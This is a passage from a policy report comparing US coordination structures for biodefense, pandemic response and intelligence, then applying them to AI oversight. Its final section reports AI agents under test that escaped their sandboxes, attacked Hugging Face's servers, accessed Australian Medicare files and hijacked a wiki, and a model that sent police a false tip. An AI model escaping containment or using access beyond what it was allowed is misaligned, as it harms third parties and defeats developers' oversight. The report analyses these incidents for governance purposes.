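The strategy's main tool had therefore never been used when COVID-19 arrived. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, noted that the first budget that might show its effects was the one for fiscal 2022, due in February 2021. The pandemic showed that the arrangement wasn't ready, but not whether it would have worked with a few more years and some funding.

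### The NSC's health security directorate

The White House's biodefense staff has appeared and disappeared under presidents of both parties. Most of this account of its early history comes from the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense.

| Year | President | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | A public health officer became the first NSC aide formally assigned to biodefense |
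| After the 2000 election | George W. Bush | The White House eliminated the position |
| 2002 | George W. Bush | Ridge set up a biodefense office of four people in the new Homeland Security Council |
| 2009 | Obama | The White House closed that office and spread its work among several NSC units |
| 2016 | Obama | After the Ebola epidemic, the NSC created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense |
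| 2018 | Trump | The NSC merged the directorate into one that also handled weapons proliferation |
| 2021 | Biden | The NSC restored a separate directorate |

The 2018 merger became the most disputed of these changes. It was part of the staff reorganization in which John Bolton also eliminated the cybersecurity coordinator's job. Rear Adm. Timothy Ziemer, who ran the directorate, left in May 2018, and the NSC didn't name a successor who worked only on global health.

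Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, argued in the Washington Post in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the government's reaction to COVID-19. She thought a senior official with a dedicated staff would have pushed agencies to act on early warnings. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the experts had stayed and that their work belonged in one directorate, because natural outbreaks and biological weapons require many of the same preparations. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, declined to call the closure a mistake when asked in Congress, but said, "It would be nice if the office was still there."

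Morrison's argument about warnings is the stronger one. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, was pressing for restrictions on travel from China in January 2020, and his boss, Robert O'Brien, told Trump on January 28 that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. Trump announced travel restrictions three days later. The general danger had also been raised in May 2017, when Klain told the biodefense panel that Trump's advisers would someday have to discuss "a catastrophe of historic proportions" with him, according to congressional testimony by the panel's director, Asha George (2023).

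Cameron's argument is stronger on preparation. Officials at two agencies told GAO that turnover among NSC staff had caused a "lapse in momentum" in carrying out the 2018 strategy. GAO didn't attribute the turnover to the merger, so this evidence is only suggestive. But the NSC staff had to approve the overdue roles and measures, and a full-time health director would have had more reason to finish them.

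### Three leads in 50 days

On January 29, 2020, eight days after officials announced the first confirmed American case, the White House set up a coronavirus task force under Health Secretary Alex Azar. He was an obvious choice because his department included the CDC, the FDA and the NIH, and he could declare a public health emergency, which he did on January 31.

On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and stock prices fell. The next day Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge, and health officials had to clear their public statements with his office. Pence could summon any cabinet secretary, which Azar couldn't. This resembled the arrangement the 2015 panel had wanted, but Pence took over weeks into an outbreak, with no permanent council and no record of shaping budgets, so we can learn little from his role about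 how the panel's full plan would have worked.

The third change came in mid-March. Trump declared a national emergency on March 13, and a federal response plan dated that day still named the health department as the lead agency. Within a week the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, was running operations under Pence's task force. By then states were desperately short of masks, ventilators and hospital beds, and FEMA had regional offices and long experience of delivering supplies to governors. But it had never handled a disaster in every state at once, and Homeland Security's inspector general later found that it lacked reliable data for deciding where to send scarce equipment.

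Each change addressed a weakness in the previous arrangement. Azar had medical authority but couldn't direct other departments, and Pence could direct them but had no agency to move supplies. However, officials made these changes during the emergency, when governors and hospitals were trying to find out whom to call. In the summer, FEMA began handing supply work back to the health department, and in September GAO was still urging the two agencies to write down who would do what.

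The government had a chance to discover the problem earlier, when the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the exercise, a flu virus from China spread across the United States. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and found that the health department lacked the money and legal authority to lead the others. Federal agencies run many such exercises but don't routinely work together to monitor the results, according to GAO.

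### What a clearer lead could have fixed

A clearer chain of command would have solved only some of the problems of 2020.

| Problem | Main cause | Would clearer leadership have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the health department disagreed over who was responsible for Americans evacuated from Wuhan | Structure | Yes |
| States and federal agencies bid against each other for masks | Shortage, made worse by structure | Partly |
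| The national stockpile held about 1% of the masks a severe pandemic would need | Money | Only if the leader controlled budgets years earlier |
| The CDC's first test kits failed in many state laboratories | Laboratory error and slow approval of alternatives | Very little |
| Hospitals had to change how they reported data in July | Weak data systems | A little |
| Trump played down the danger in public | Political judgment | No |

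The testing failure is the clearest example of a problem that reorganization wouldn't have solved. The CDC began sending out its test kits in early February, and state laboratories soon reported that the kits didn't work properly. The FDA didn't let other laboratories use their own tests without prior approval until February 29. Azar already oversaw both agencies, so the delay of more than three weeks wasn't caused by a dispute between departments.

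The mask shortage began years earlier, after the stockpile distributed most of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced nearly as many as the health department thought it would need. A vice president with the budget role that the 2015 panel proposed might have noticed the shortfall, but he would still have had to persuade Congress to pay for masks that might sit unused for decades.

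The response also depended on the president's own choices. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on February 7 that the virus was "deadly stuff", and in March that he liked playing it down. His administration had also inherited a pandemic playbook from Obama's NSC, which officials had "thrown onto a shelf", according to the Politico account quoted in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). A coordinator could have reminded Trump of the playbook but could not have made him follow it.

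Structure and political judgment aren't entirely separate, though. Moving the lead to the White House gave the response more authority over other departments, but it also put the CDC's public statements under the control of people close to the president in an election year. White House leadership would have the same effects in an AI emergency if the government had to decide whether to tell the public about a dangerous model.

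The response also had one large success, Operation Warp Speed, which the health and defense departments launched in May 2020. A vaccine scientist, Moncef Slaoui, and an Army general, Gustave Perna, led it. The program had billions of dollars and could buy doses before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. The FDA authorized the first vaccine that December, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The program does not deserve all the credit, since government scientists had studied related viruses for years and Pfizer developed that first vaccine without the program's research money. Still, the example shows that two departments can share a job when they have a specific product to deliver and the money to do it.

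In January 2022 GAO added the health department's leadership and coordination of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal activities, those most vulnerable to mismanagement or most in need of reform. Of 115 recommendations it had made on the subject since 2007, 72 were still open. GAO described five persistent weaknesses: unclear roles, incomplete data, inconsistent communication, a lack of transparency, and a poor understanding of what state governments and other partners could do. Changing the chain of command would fairly directly address only the unclear roles. The department was still on the list in 2025. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) again called for better coordination, this time among the department's own preparedness programs, which had given states and other jurisdictions almost $900 million in fiscal 2024.

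### Back to the White House

In October 2022 President Biden reversed the 2018 arrangement by issuing a new National Biodefense Strategy and a memorandum that put the national security adviser and the NSC staff in charge of it, in place of the health secretary's committee. The plan set measurable goals, such as developing a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. White House direction made it easier to settle disputes among departments, but Congress didn't approve the funding Biden had requested for pandemic preparedness, about $88 billion over five years.

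Congress wanted something more durable than a memorandum, so it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Biden signed in December 2022 as part of a spending law. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and doctor who had been running the NSC's health directorate. The announcement, republished in HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023), called it "a permanent office". The office took over from the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, and the law required it to report to Congress every two years on the country's preparedness.

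The office held regular meetings at which agencies shared their plans for bird flu and other threats. That work stopped when Trump returned to power on January 20, 2025. By March, the office was about to shrink to one staff member, and it wasn't clear whom that person reported to, Brenda Goodman wrote for CNN. She put the earlier staff at about 20, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15.

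Trump chose Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who had advised the 2015 panel, as his senior pandemic official. Think Global Health wrote in mid-2025 that the office had had no director since the inauguration, while NOTUS describes Parker as its appointed leader. The accounts may differ because Parker worked at the NSC. He left that July, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025), and the office stood empty for about a year.

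In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, on loan from the health department to lead the office. It also reappointed Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, to the National Security Council (NSC). Former officials told NOTUS that both women were well qualified, but one said that "an army of one" couldn't run the office. A White House spokesperson replied that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

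That defense is reasonable if the councils have enough staff, since the law's purpose was coordination. But a former official told NOTUS that turnover at the NSC and the White House science office had delayed the new rules on dangerous biological research, which suggests the work did suffer. Having three councils also raises the question of who decides when they disagree.

KFF, a health policy research group, still listed Brenner as director of the pandemic office on November 18 in *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*. On November 30, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that she would become acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). In early December it was unclear who would run the pandemic office.

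In 2007 Congress created a White House coordinator for preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and required Senate confirmation. President Bush never filled the job. President Obama appointed two people in succession without seeking Senate confirmation for either, and the job was vacant again by 2015. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense observed that Congress had not made presidents comply, seemingly out of respect for their right to organize their own staff.

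The National Cyber Director's office has done better. It has gone long periods without a confirmed director, but no president has emptied it. One difference is that its director needs Senate confirmation and the pandemic office's doesn't, so senators have a regular occasion to ask about the cyber job. Confirmation can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't help the weapons coordinator. Trump's White House also wanted a cyber office, but it associated the pandemic office with Biden's response to COVID-19.

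Unlike the NSC's health directorate, the pandemic office was created by statute. Trump could leave it empty but couldn't abolish it, so he could restaff it in 2026 without asking Congress. A White House AI coordinator backed only by a statute would have the same modest protection. Congress could strengthen that protection by giving the coordinator's office its own budget and by withholding some other White House money while the director's post was vacant.

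## How the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies

Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) stronger powers over other departments' agencies than the cyber or pandemic coordinators have had. The DNI heads the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community and builds most of their budget. The office has existed since 2005, long enough to show how much a coordinator with budget and statutory powers can achieve. The office's limits matter for AI because the current director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

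### The problem and the 2004 compromise

In January 2000 CIA officers tracked an al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, to a meeting in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March they learned that another man from the meeting, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't ask the State Department to put the two on its watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them on September 11, when both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

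The 9/11 Commission, which reported in July 2004, traced part of this failure to how the government had organized intelligence. One official, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA, advised the president and was supposed to manage all the other agencies. He had little power to manage them, since most of the money went through the Pentagon and he couldn't choose or dismiss their heads. In December 1998 the director, George Tenet, wrote to his deputies that "we are at war" with Osama bin Laden and that he wanted no resources spared. The commission found that the memo had little effect, even inside the CIA.

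The commission wanted a national intelligence director in the Executive Office of the President, with control of the agencies' appropriations and a say in who ran them. Rep. Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill in November 2004 because he feared that commanders would lose their claim on satellites and intercepts in wartime. The compromise was section 1018 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which President Bush signed on December 17. Under section 1018, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence*, the president must put the director's powers into effect in a way that "respects and does not abrogate the statutory responsibilities of the heads of the departments". It cites some of the laws that assign those responsibilities, including the one that organizes the Energy Department.

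Congress also barred the DNI's position from being in the Executive Office of the President, and barred the DNI from running the CIA or any other intelligence agency at the same time. The DNI got more legal authority than the old director but, unlike him, does not command the CIA's officers. The agencies the DNI was supposed to lead stayed where they were. Nine belong to the Pentagon, including the NSA, and seven to the Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury departments. Only the CIA and the DNI's own office are outside any department.

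### Money and people

The DNI's strongest power is over the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves the whole government. The administration's fiscal 2027 request for the program was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. Code requires the DNI to give the agencies guidance, collect their proposals and "develop and determine" one budget for the president. Department heads can attach comments. After Congress appropriates the money, the White House budget office releases it at the DNI's "exclusive direction". If a department's comptroller disregards the DNI's instructions, the DNI must report it to the president and Congress within 15 days. The National Cyber Director can only review other agencies' budget proposals and give advice.

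The money still passes through the departments that house the agencies, and the DNI has much less say over the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for tactical intelligence. The defense secretary draws up that program's budget, and the DNI only takes part. The Congressional Research Service (2024) put the National Intelligence Program at $76.5 billion and the Military Intelligence Program at $29.8 billion for fiscal 2024. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program*, the defense secretary must also make sure that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies have enough money to meet the Pentagon's own needs. The DNI and the defense secretary therefore share responsibility for the NSA's budget, but only the defense secretary is the NSA director's boss.

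Moving money during the year is harder for the DNI than planning the budget. The DNI needs the budget office's approval, must consult the affected departments, and can move money only to a higher-priority intelligence activity. In a single year, the DNI can take less than $150 million from any one department or agency, and less than 5% of its share of the program. The percentage is the tighter limit for an agency with less than $3 billion, while the dollar limit works out to 1.5% for an agency with $10 billion. The DNI can exceed these limits only if the head of the department losing the money agrees.

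The 2004 act also let the DNI send up to 100 staff to a new national center in its first year and transfer others between agencies for up to two years. Congress repealed both powers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

### Joint duty, analytic standards and centers

The DNI can make service in a second intelligence agency a condition of promotion to senior jobs. These joint-duty rules work slowly, as people come up for promotion. Congress took the idea from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which generally required military officers to serve in a job shared with other branches before becoming generals or admirals. The first director, John Negroponte, started the program in 2006, and his successor, Mike McConnell, extended the requirement to most senior positions. In 2023 Congress made the DNI's personnel policies "binding", according to the amendment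 history in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*.

The DNI also sets standards for analysis. After the intelligence agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, Congress wanted analysts to be clearer about how good their sources were. A 2007 directive required analysts in every agency to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. In 2022 Congress changed the DNI's duty from encouraging sound methods to requiring them. The standards have probably met less resistance than the DNI's other powers because they govern how analysts write and don't take money or staff from any department.

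National centers bring analysts from several agencies together to work on one subject. The best known, the National Counterterrorism Center, can search the CIA's and FBI's databases and keeps the government's central database of known and suspected international terrorists, but it can't order the agencies to carry out operations. The DNI could create new centers without asking Congress until the December 2025 law removed that power. The law also gave the director 180 days to close the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center.

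### The 2008 revision of Executive Order 12333

The presidential order that assigns the intelligence agencies' duties did not match the new law for more than three years after the reform. McConnell (2008), in *Statement by the Director of National Intelligence*, gave the mismatch as a reason for the revision that President Bush signed on July 30, 2008. The White House official in charge of intelligence reform later described an "intense debate" over the revision in an account published by the CIA.

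The most useful change to the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981) requires agencies to carry out the DNI's directives. A department head who thinks a directive violates section 1018 of the 2004 act must raise the objection with the DNI, the National Security Council or the president. Previously a department could simply delay. The act and the order also give the DNI a part in choosing other agencies' leaders. For example, the defense secretary needs the DNI's agreement before recommending someone to run the NSA.

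In *Message from the Director*, Hayden (2008) told CIA employees that the revision's emphasis on cooperation among agencies was positive. Within a year, his successor was in an open dispute with the DNI.

### Blair, Panetta and the station chiefs

A CIA station chief runs the agency's work in a foreign country and by long custom also represents the other American intelligence agencies there. In May 2009 Dennis Blair, the third DNI, issued a directive that let him choose someone from another agency as that representative. He had a reasonable case, since in some countries the NSA's eavesdropping mattered more than the CIA's spies. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, quickly told his staff to disregard the directive.

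The law favored Blair, the DNI. The 2004 act made him head of the intelligence community, and the CIA isn't part of a department whose secretary could have invoked section 1018. But Panetta, the CIA director and a former congressman and White House chief of staff, appealed to the White House, which sided with the CIA after about six months. The other agencies could see that a DNI's directive depended on the president's support. The length of the dispute is almost as discouraging, because it concerned a title and nobody's safety depended on a quick answer.

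### The Christmas Day plot

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian trained by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. The bomb in his underwear caught fire without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The government had received several warnings.

- In November his father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had joined extremists in Yemen.
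- The NSA had picked up talk in Yemen of a plot involving a Nigerian.
- Abdulmutallab had a valid US visa, which the State Department missed because someone had misspelled his name.
- The National Counterterrorism Center had him in its database, but nobody had put him on the list that would have kept him off the plane.

A White House review concluded in January 2010 that the agencies had collected and shared enough information to have possibly stopped the plot, but that nobody had put it together. The government had given the CIA and the center overlapping responsibility for analyzing terrorist threats so that one might catch what the other missed, but both missed the plot. That May the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure and found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, although Congress had created the center largely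 for that purpose.

Blair announced his resignation two days after the committee released its findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory* (2011) dates the announcement to May 20. He had also lost several arguments with the White House by then, so the committee's findings were probably not the only reason he resigned.

The Detroit case is more useful for understanding coordination than the dispute over station chiefs, because the agencies mostly cooperated. In 2000 and 2001, the CIA hadn't told the FBI what it knew. By 2009, analysts in two places could read the important reports, but none of them was specifically responsible for following up a vague warning about one man. An office that collected every frontier model's test results could fail in the same way unless someone had a duty to decide what the results meant.

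### Gains and how solid they are

James Clapper became DNI in August 2010 and stayed for more than six years, longer than anyone else. He had run two of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, so he knew how their leaders would react to orders from outside. He appointed national intelligence managers instead of testing his legal authority. Each manager was responsible for following one region or subject across all the agencies and finding gaps in what they collected.

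Defenders of the office often cite the search for bin Laden, which ended with the raid of May 2011. The CIA led the search, the NSA supplied intercepts, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyzed satellite images of his house in Pakistan. This is good evidence that the agencies could work together well, but weaker evidence that the DNI contributed, since the three might have done the same under the old system with the president demanding results.

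Information sharing probably improved more than anything else. A 2009 directive let analysts find out that another agency's report existed and required that agency to justify any refusal to share it. Wider access also carried a risk of leaks. In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a Pentagon network and gave them to WikiLeaks, and the State Department then cut the network's access to its cables. An AI regulator that shared developers' secrets widely within the government would run a similar risk.

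Evaluations of the office have been mixed. Its inspector general found in November 2008 that many employees, including senior officials, couldn't clearly explain what the office was for. GAO reported in 2012 that the joint-duty program lacked an overall strategy. Thomas Fingar argues in *Reducing Uncertainty* (2011) that common standards and closer cooperation improved analysis, but he had led that work himself, overseeing analysis for the first two directors. Outsiders can't easily check his claim because the analysis is classified.

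### Scholars on whether to centralize

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the 9/11 Commission had proposed the wrong remedy. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he argued that surprise attacks often succeed because the warning signs look ordinary beforehand, and that no reorganization can change this. He expected a new layer between the agencies and the president to slow information down and filter out disagreement.

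Posner and the economist Luis Garicano developed the argument in *Intelligence Failures* (2005). They compared September 11, when the agencies missed a real danger, with Iraq, when they reported weapons that didn't exist. An organization that makes it easier to raise an alarm will miss fewer real dangers but report more false ones. They also argued that centralizing gives analysts a reason to tell a single boss what he already believes, and leaves fewer independent agencies to contradict them.

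In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell took a middle position on overlap among agencies. She weighed its usual benefits and costs, along with the risk, especially important in intelligence, that rival agencies may hide information from one another. She applied the same analysis to congressional committees and criticized reformers for assuming that merging was better in both cases. Overlap didn't help in the 2009 Detroit bombing plot, since the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had the same material and overlooked the same thing.

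Zegart worried more that the agencies would hardly change. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she examined a dozen studies published between 1991 and September 2001 and counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. The government had fully carried out only 35. She blamed the agencies' habits, presidents with little to gain from fighting them, and a political system that makes reforms easy to block.

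The record supports Zegart, who feared that the agencies would be too strong for any director, more than Posner, who feared that the director would be too strong. A director who lost a dispute with the CIA over a title was in no position to impose one view on 18 organizations, and the Pentagon kept all of its agencies. But Posner was right that the new office would become a layer of bureaucracy, and that complaint eventually persuaded Congress.

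### Cutting the office back

In June 2025 Sen. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed capping the DNI's staff at 650, down from about 1,600. Two months later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced she would cut the office's workforce by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. She closed or shrank the centers that tracked foreign influence operations and cyber threats. She and Cotton argued that the office duplicated the agencies' work and had grown far beyond what Congress intended.

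Congress left Cotton's staff limit out of the December 2025 law and told the DNI to propose a staffing level within 120 days. It still authorized nearly $679 million for the office's main account, plus a classified amount. The $679 million is about 45 times the budget of CAISI, which tests frontier models, so even a smaller DNI's office has far more resources than CAISI.

Even a smaller Office of the Director of National Intelligence can put pressure on analysts. In May 2025, Director Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, after the council contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. Her office accused them of politicizing intelligence, and critics accused her of the same. The December law requires the NSA and four other agencies to survey their analysts about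 bias and political pressure.

In May 2026 the committee voted 14 to 3 to approve another bill. It would abolish several of the DNI's offices and councils, move the National Intelligence University to the Pentagon's university, and limit the counterterrorism center to international terrorism. It would also write the 2007 analytic standards into law. Like the pending AI bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

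Section 308 of the bill would specify that the DNI has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions, a limit the CIA has had since 1947. Cotton and four other Republicans wrote that domestic matters without a foreign connection belong to law enforcement. Their concern dates back at least to the 1970s, when congressional investigators found that the CIA and the NSA had spied on Americans. About two months after they published this view, President Trump gave the DNI a leading role in domestic AI policy.

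### Which of Clayton's powers reach AI

Clayton took office as the ninth DNI on August 3, 2026. According to Financial Express, he had built up a law firm's cybersecurity practice, served as a federal prosecutor in New York and chaired the SEC while it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions. As a prosecutor and SEC chair, he could investigate companies and take them to court. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that he would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, but the DNI's powers were not designed for that role.

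| The DNI's power | NSA | Commerce | Energy | Private AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the budget | Yes, for national intelligence | No | Its intelligence office only | No |
| Move money | Within the legal limits | Only for shared intelligence systems | Mainly its intelligence office | No |
| Set priorities for collection and analysis | Yes | No | Its intelligence office only | No |
| Set personnel and analytic rules | Yes | No | Its intelligence office only | No |
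| Approve the choice of leader | Yes | No | Its intelligence office only | No |
| Set policy on intelligence agencies' own use of AI | Yes | No | Its intelligence office only | Indirectly, as suppliers |

Clayton has the most influence at the NSA. He can make foreign AI programs a higher priority for its spies and analysts and give the work more money. But the NSA director decides which American models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409, and the DNI is not among the officials the director must consult.

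The DNI's powers within the Energy Department cover only one small intelligence office. The energy secretary controls the national laboratories and their supercomputers, which would matter most for testing AI, and section 1018 specifically protects the secretary's authority.

No part of the Commerce Department belongs to the intelligence community, so Clayton can't direct CAISI's testers or the officials who run export controls. The pending bill would give the DNI a small role in export licensing. At least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of AI technology, such as advanced chips or a model's underlying data, the DNI would have to send the president and Congress an analysis of the risks. Commerce could ignore the analysis but couldn't issue the license until the 90 days had passed. In June 2026, Commerce restored access to Mythos and Fable in less than three weeks. Under this rule,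 it could have done so that quickly only by lifting the license requirement, not by granting licenses.

The DNI also has a right to see nearly all national security intelligence that any federal agency collects. Current law defines such intelligence broadly enough that Clayton could ask for CAISI's test results, though Commerce might answer that a safety test isn't intelligence. The bill would limit the definition to foreign threats, so the DNI would have no clear right to information about a model built in California that escaped its developer's control without foreign involvement.

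As DNI, Clayton can't inspect a developer, demand its records or order it to stop. His only leverage over developers is that the intelligence agencies buy their products. The bill would use that leverage in one narrow case, by barring the agencies from using AI models that have produced child sexual abuse material or sexual images of adults without their consent, unless the agencies add safeguards or the company fixes the problem. The DNI could set similar conditions on containment, but a company could decline the contract and keep running the model.

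The DNI also couldn't create the AI testing center that the National Cyber Director proposed in the spring for the DNI's office, because Congress had already repealed the power to set up new centers. The president or Congress would have to create it.

It is unclear whether the 2004 act, as amended, covers the DNI's AI job. The act used to require the DNI to perform any other functions the president assigned. In 2022 Congress narrowed this to "intelligence-related functions", and in 2024 it required the DNI to notify the intelligence committees immediately, in writing, of any such assignment. Foreign theft of American models is plainly related to intelligence, but auditing whether a company can control its own model is much less clearly so. A lawsuit is unlikely, because Clayton's task force only recommends and persuades. His influence over Commerce and Energy comes from chairing the task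 force with Trump's backing, and he could lose that influence when its 120 days end in February.

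## One loss-of-control incident under each structure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. The public record shows fairly well what companies and governments did, but what they would have done under a single regulator, a lead agency or White House coordination must be judged from the bills before Congress and from how agencies behaved in earlier emergencies.

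### Two timelines

Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
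| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

An incident in Australia took much longer to come out. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on September 10. The company had learned of the incident in August, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarizes a Guardian report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens'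 personal data.

These dates imply that OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access and between 10 and 40 more to report it. Most reporting laws set deadlines that run from when a company discovers an incident, so they could have shortened only the delay in reporting. Anthropic was also slow to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

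### What happened in July 2026

No federal rule governed how securely OpenAI had to contain a model during a test. The voluntary system under Executive Order 14409 was unfinished and mainly concerned access before release. OpenAI (2026) described the main model in the attack as a research prototype that it never intended to release.

No federal official was monitoring OpenAI from inside the company. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had no federal duty to report those signs or the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

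State law didn't fill the gap. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But a state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why state law probably did not require a report of the attack. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack arguably met the first two conditions but probably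 did not show the higher risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions until they investigate, and reports are meant to give them the information to start investigating.

The European Union has a broader reporting duty, but it may not have applied to the attack. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The Commission still learned of the attack before the public did, because OpenAI told it directly, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue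 AI agent hacks*. In a separate case, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in May, and outside researchers found the problem before the company or any government did.

CAISI had finished its extra evaluations of GPT-5.6 by July 7, four days before the attack. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than customers get. Testing a product before release therefore provides little information about the risk the same model poses inside its developer's laboratory.

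No official ordered a halt. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Commerce could have tried export controls again, but they would have fit even less well because OpenAI didn't offer the model to customers. At most, they might have kept the company's foreign employees from working on it.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its analysts then tried to use leading AI models to study more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they finished it with a model they could download and run themselves. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access with fewer restrictions. A federal agency responsible for helping victims could have requested that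 access on the first day.

Directive 41 already assigned tasks to the FBI and CISA, but the public saw little of their work. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's public statement listed the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research as helping with its investigation, but listed no US agency.

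OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could study. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, July 7 to 13. Both periods exclude the irregular activity in May and the six days after the attack during which OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

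Congress could ask questions but had little leverage. On July 31, Reps. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI seemed not to have detected the attack as it happened.

### Under a single regulator

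Suppose a law like the SAFE Act had been fully in force by spring 2026, with government evaluators inside OpenAI and a Commerce secretary who could order an emergency halt.

A legal reporting deadline would have changed little after the attack. Lieu's bill sets a deadline of 15 days from discovery, which would have given OpenAI until August 3 to report, and it went public on July 21. The law would have helped more if it also covered near misses, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends. OpenAI would then have had to report the irregular activity in May by June 15 at the latest, 26 days before the attack.

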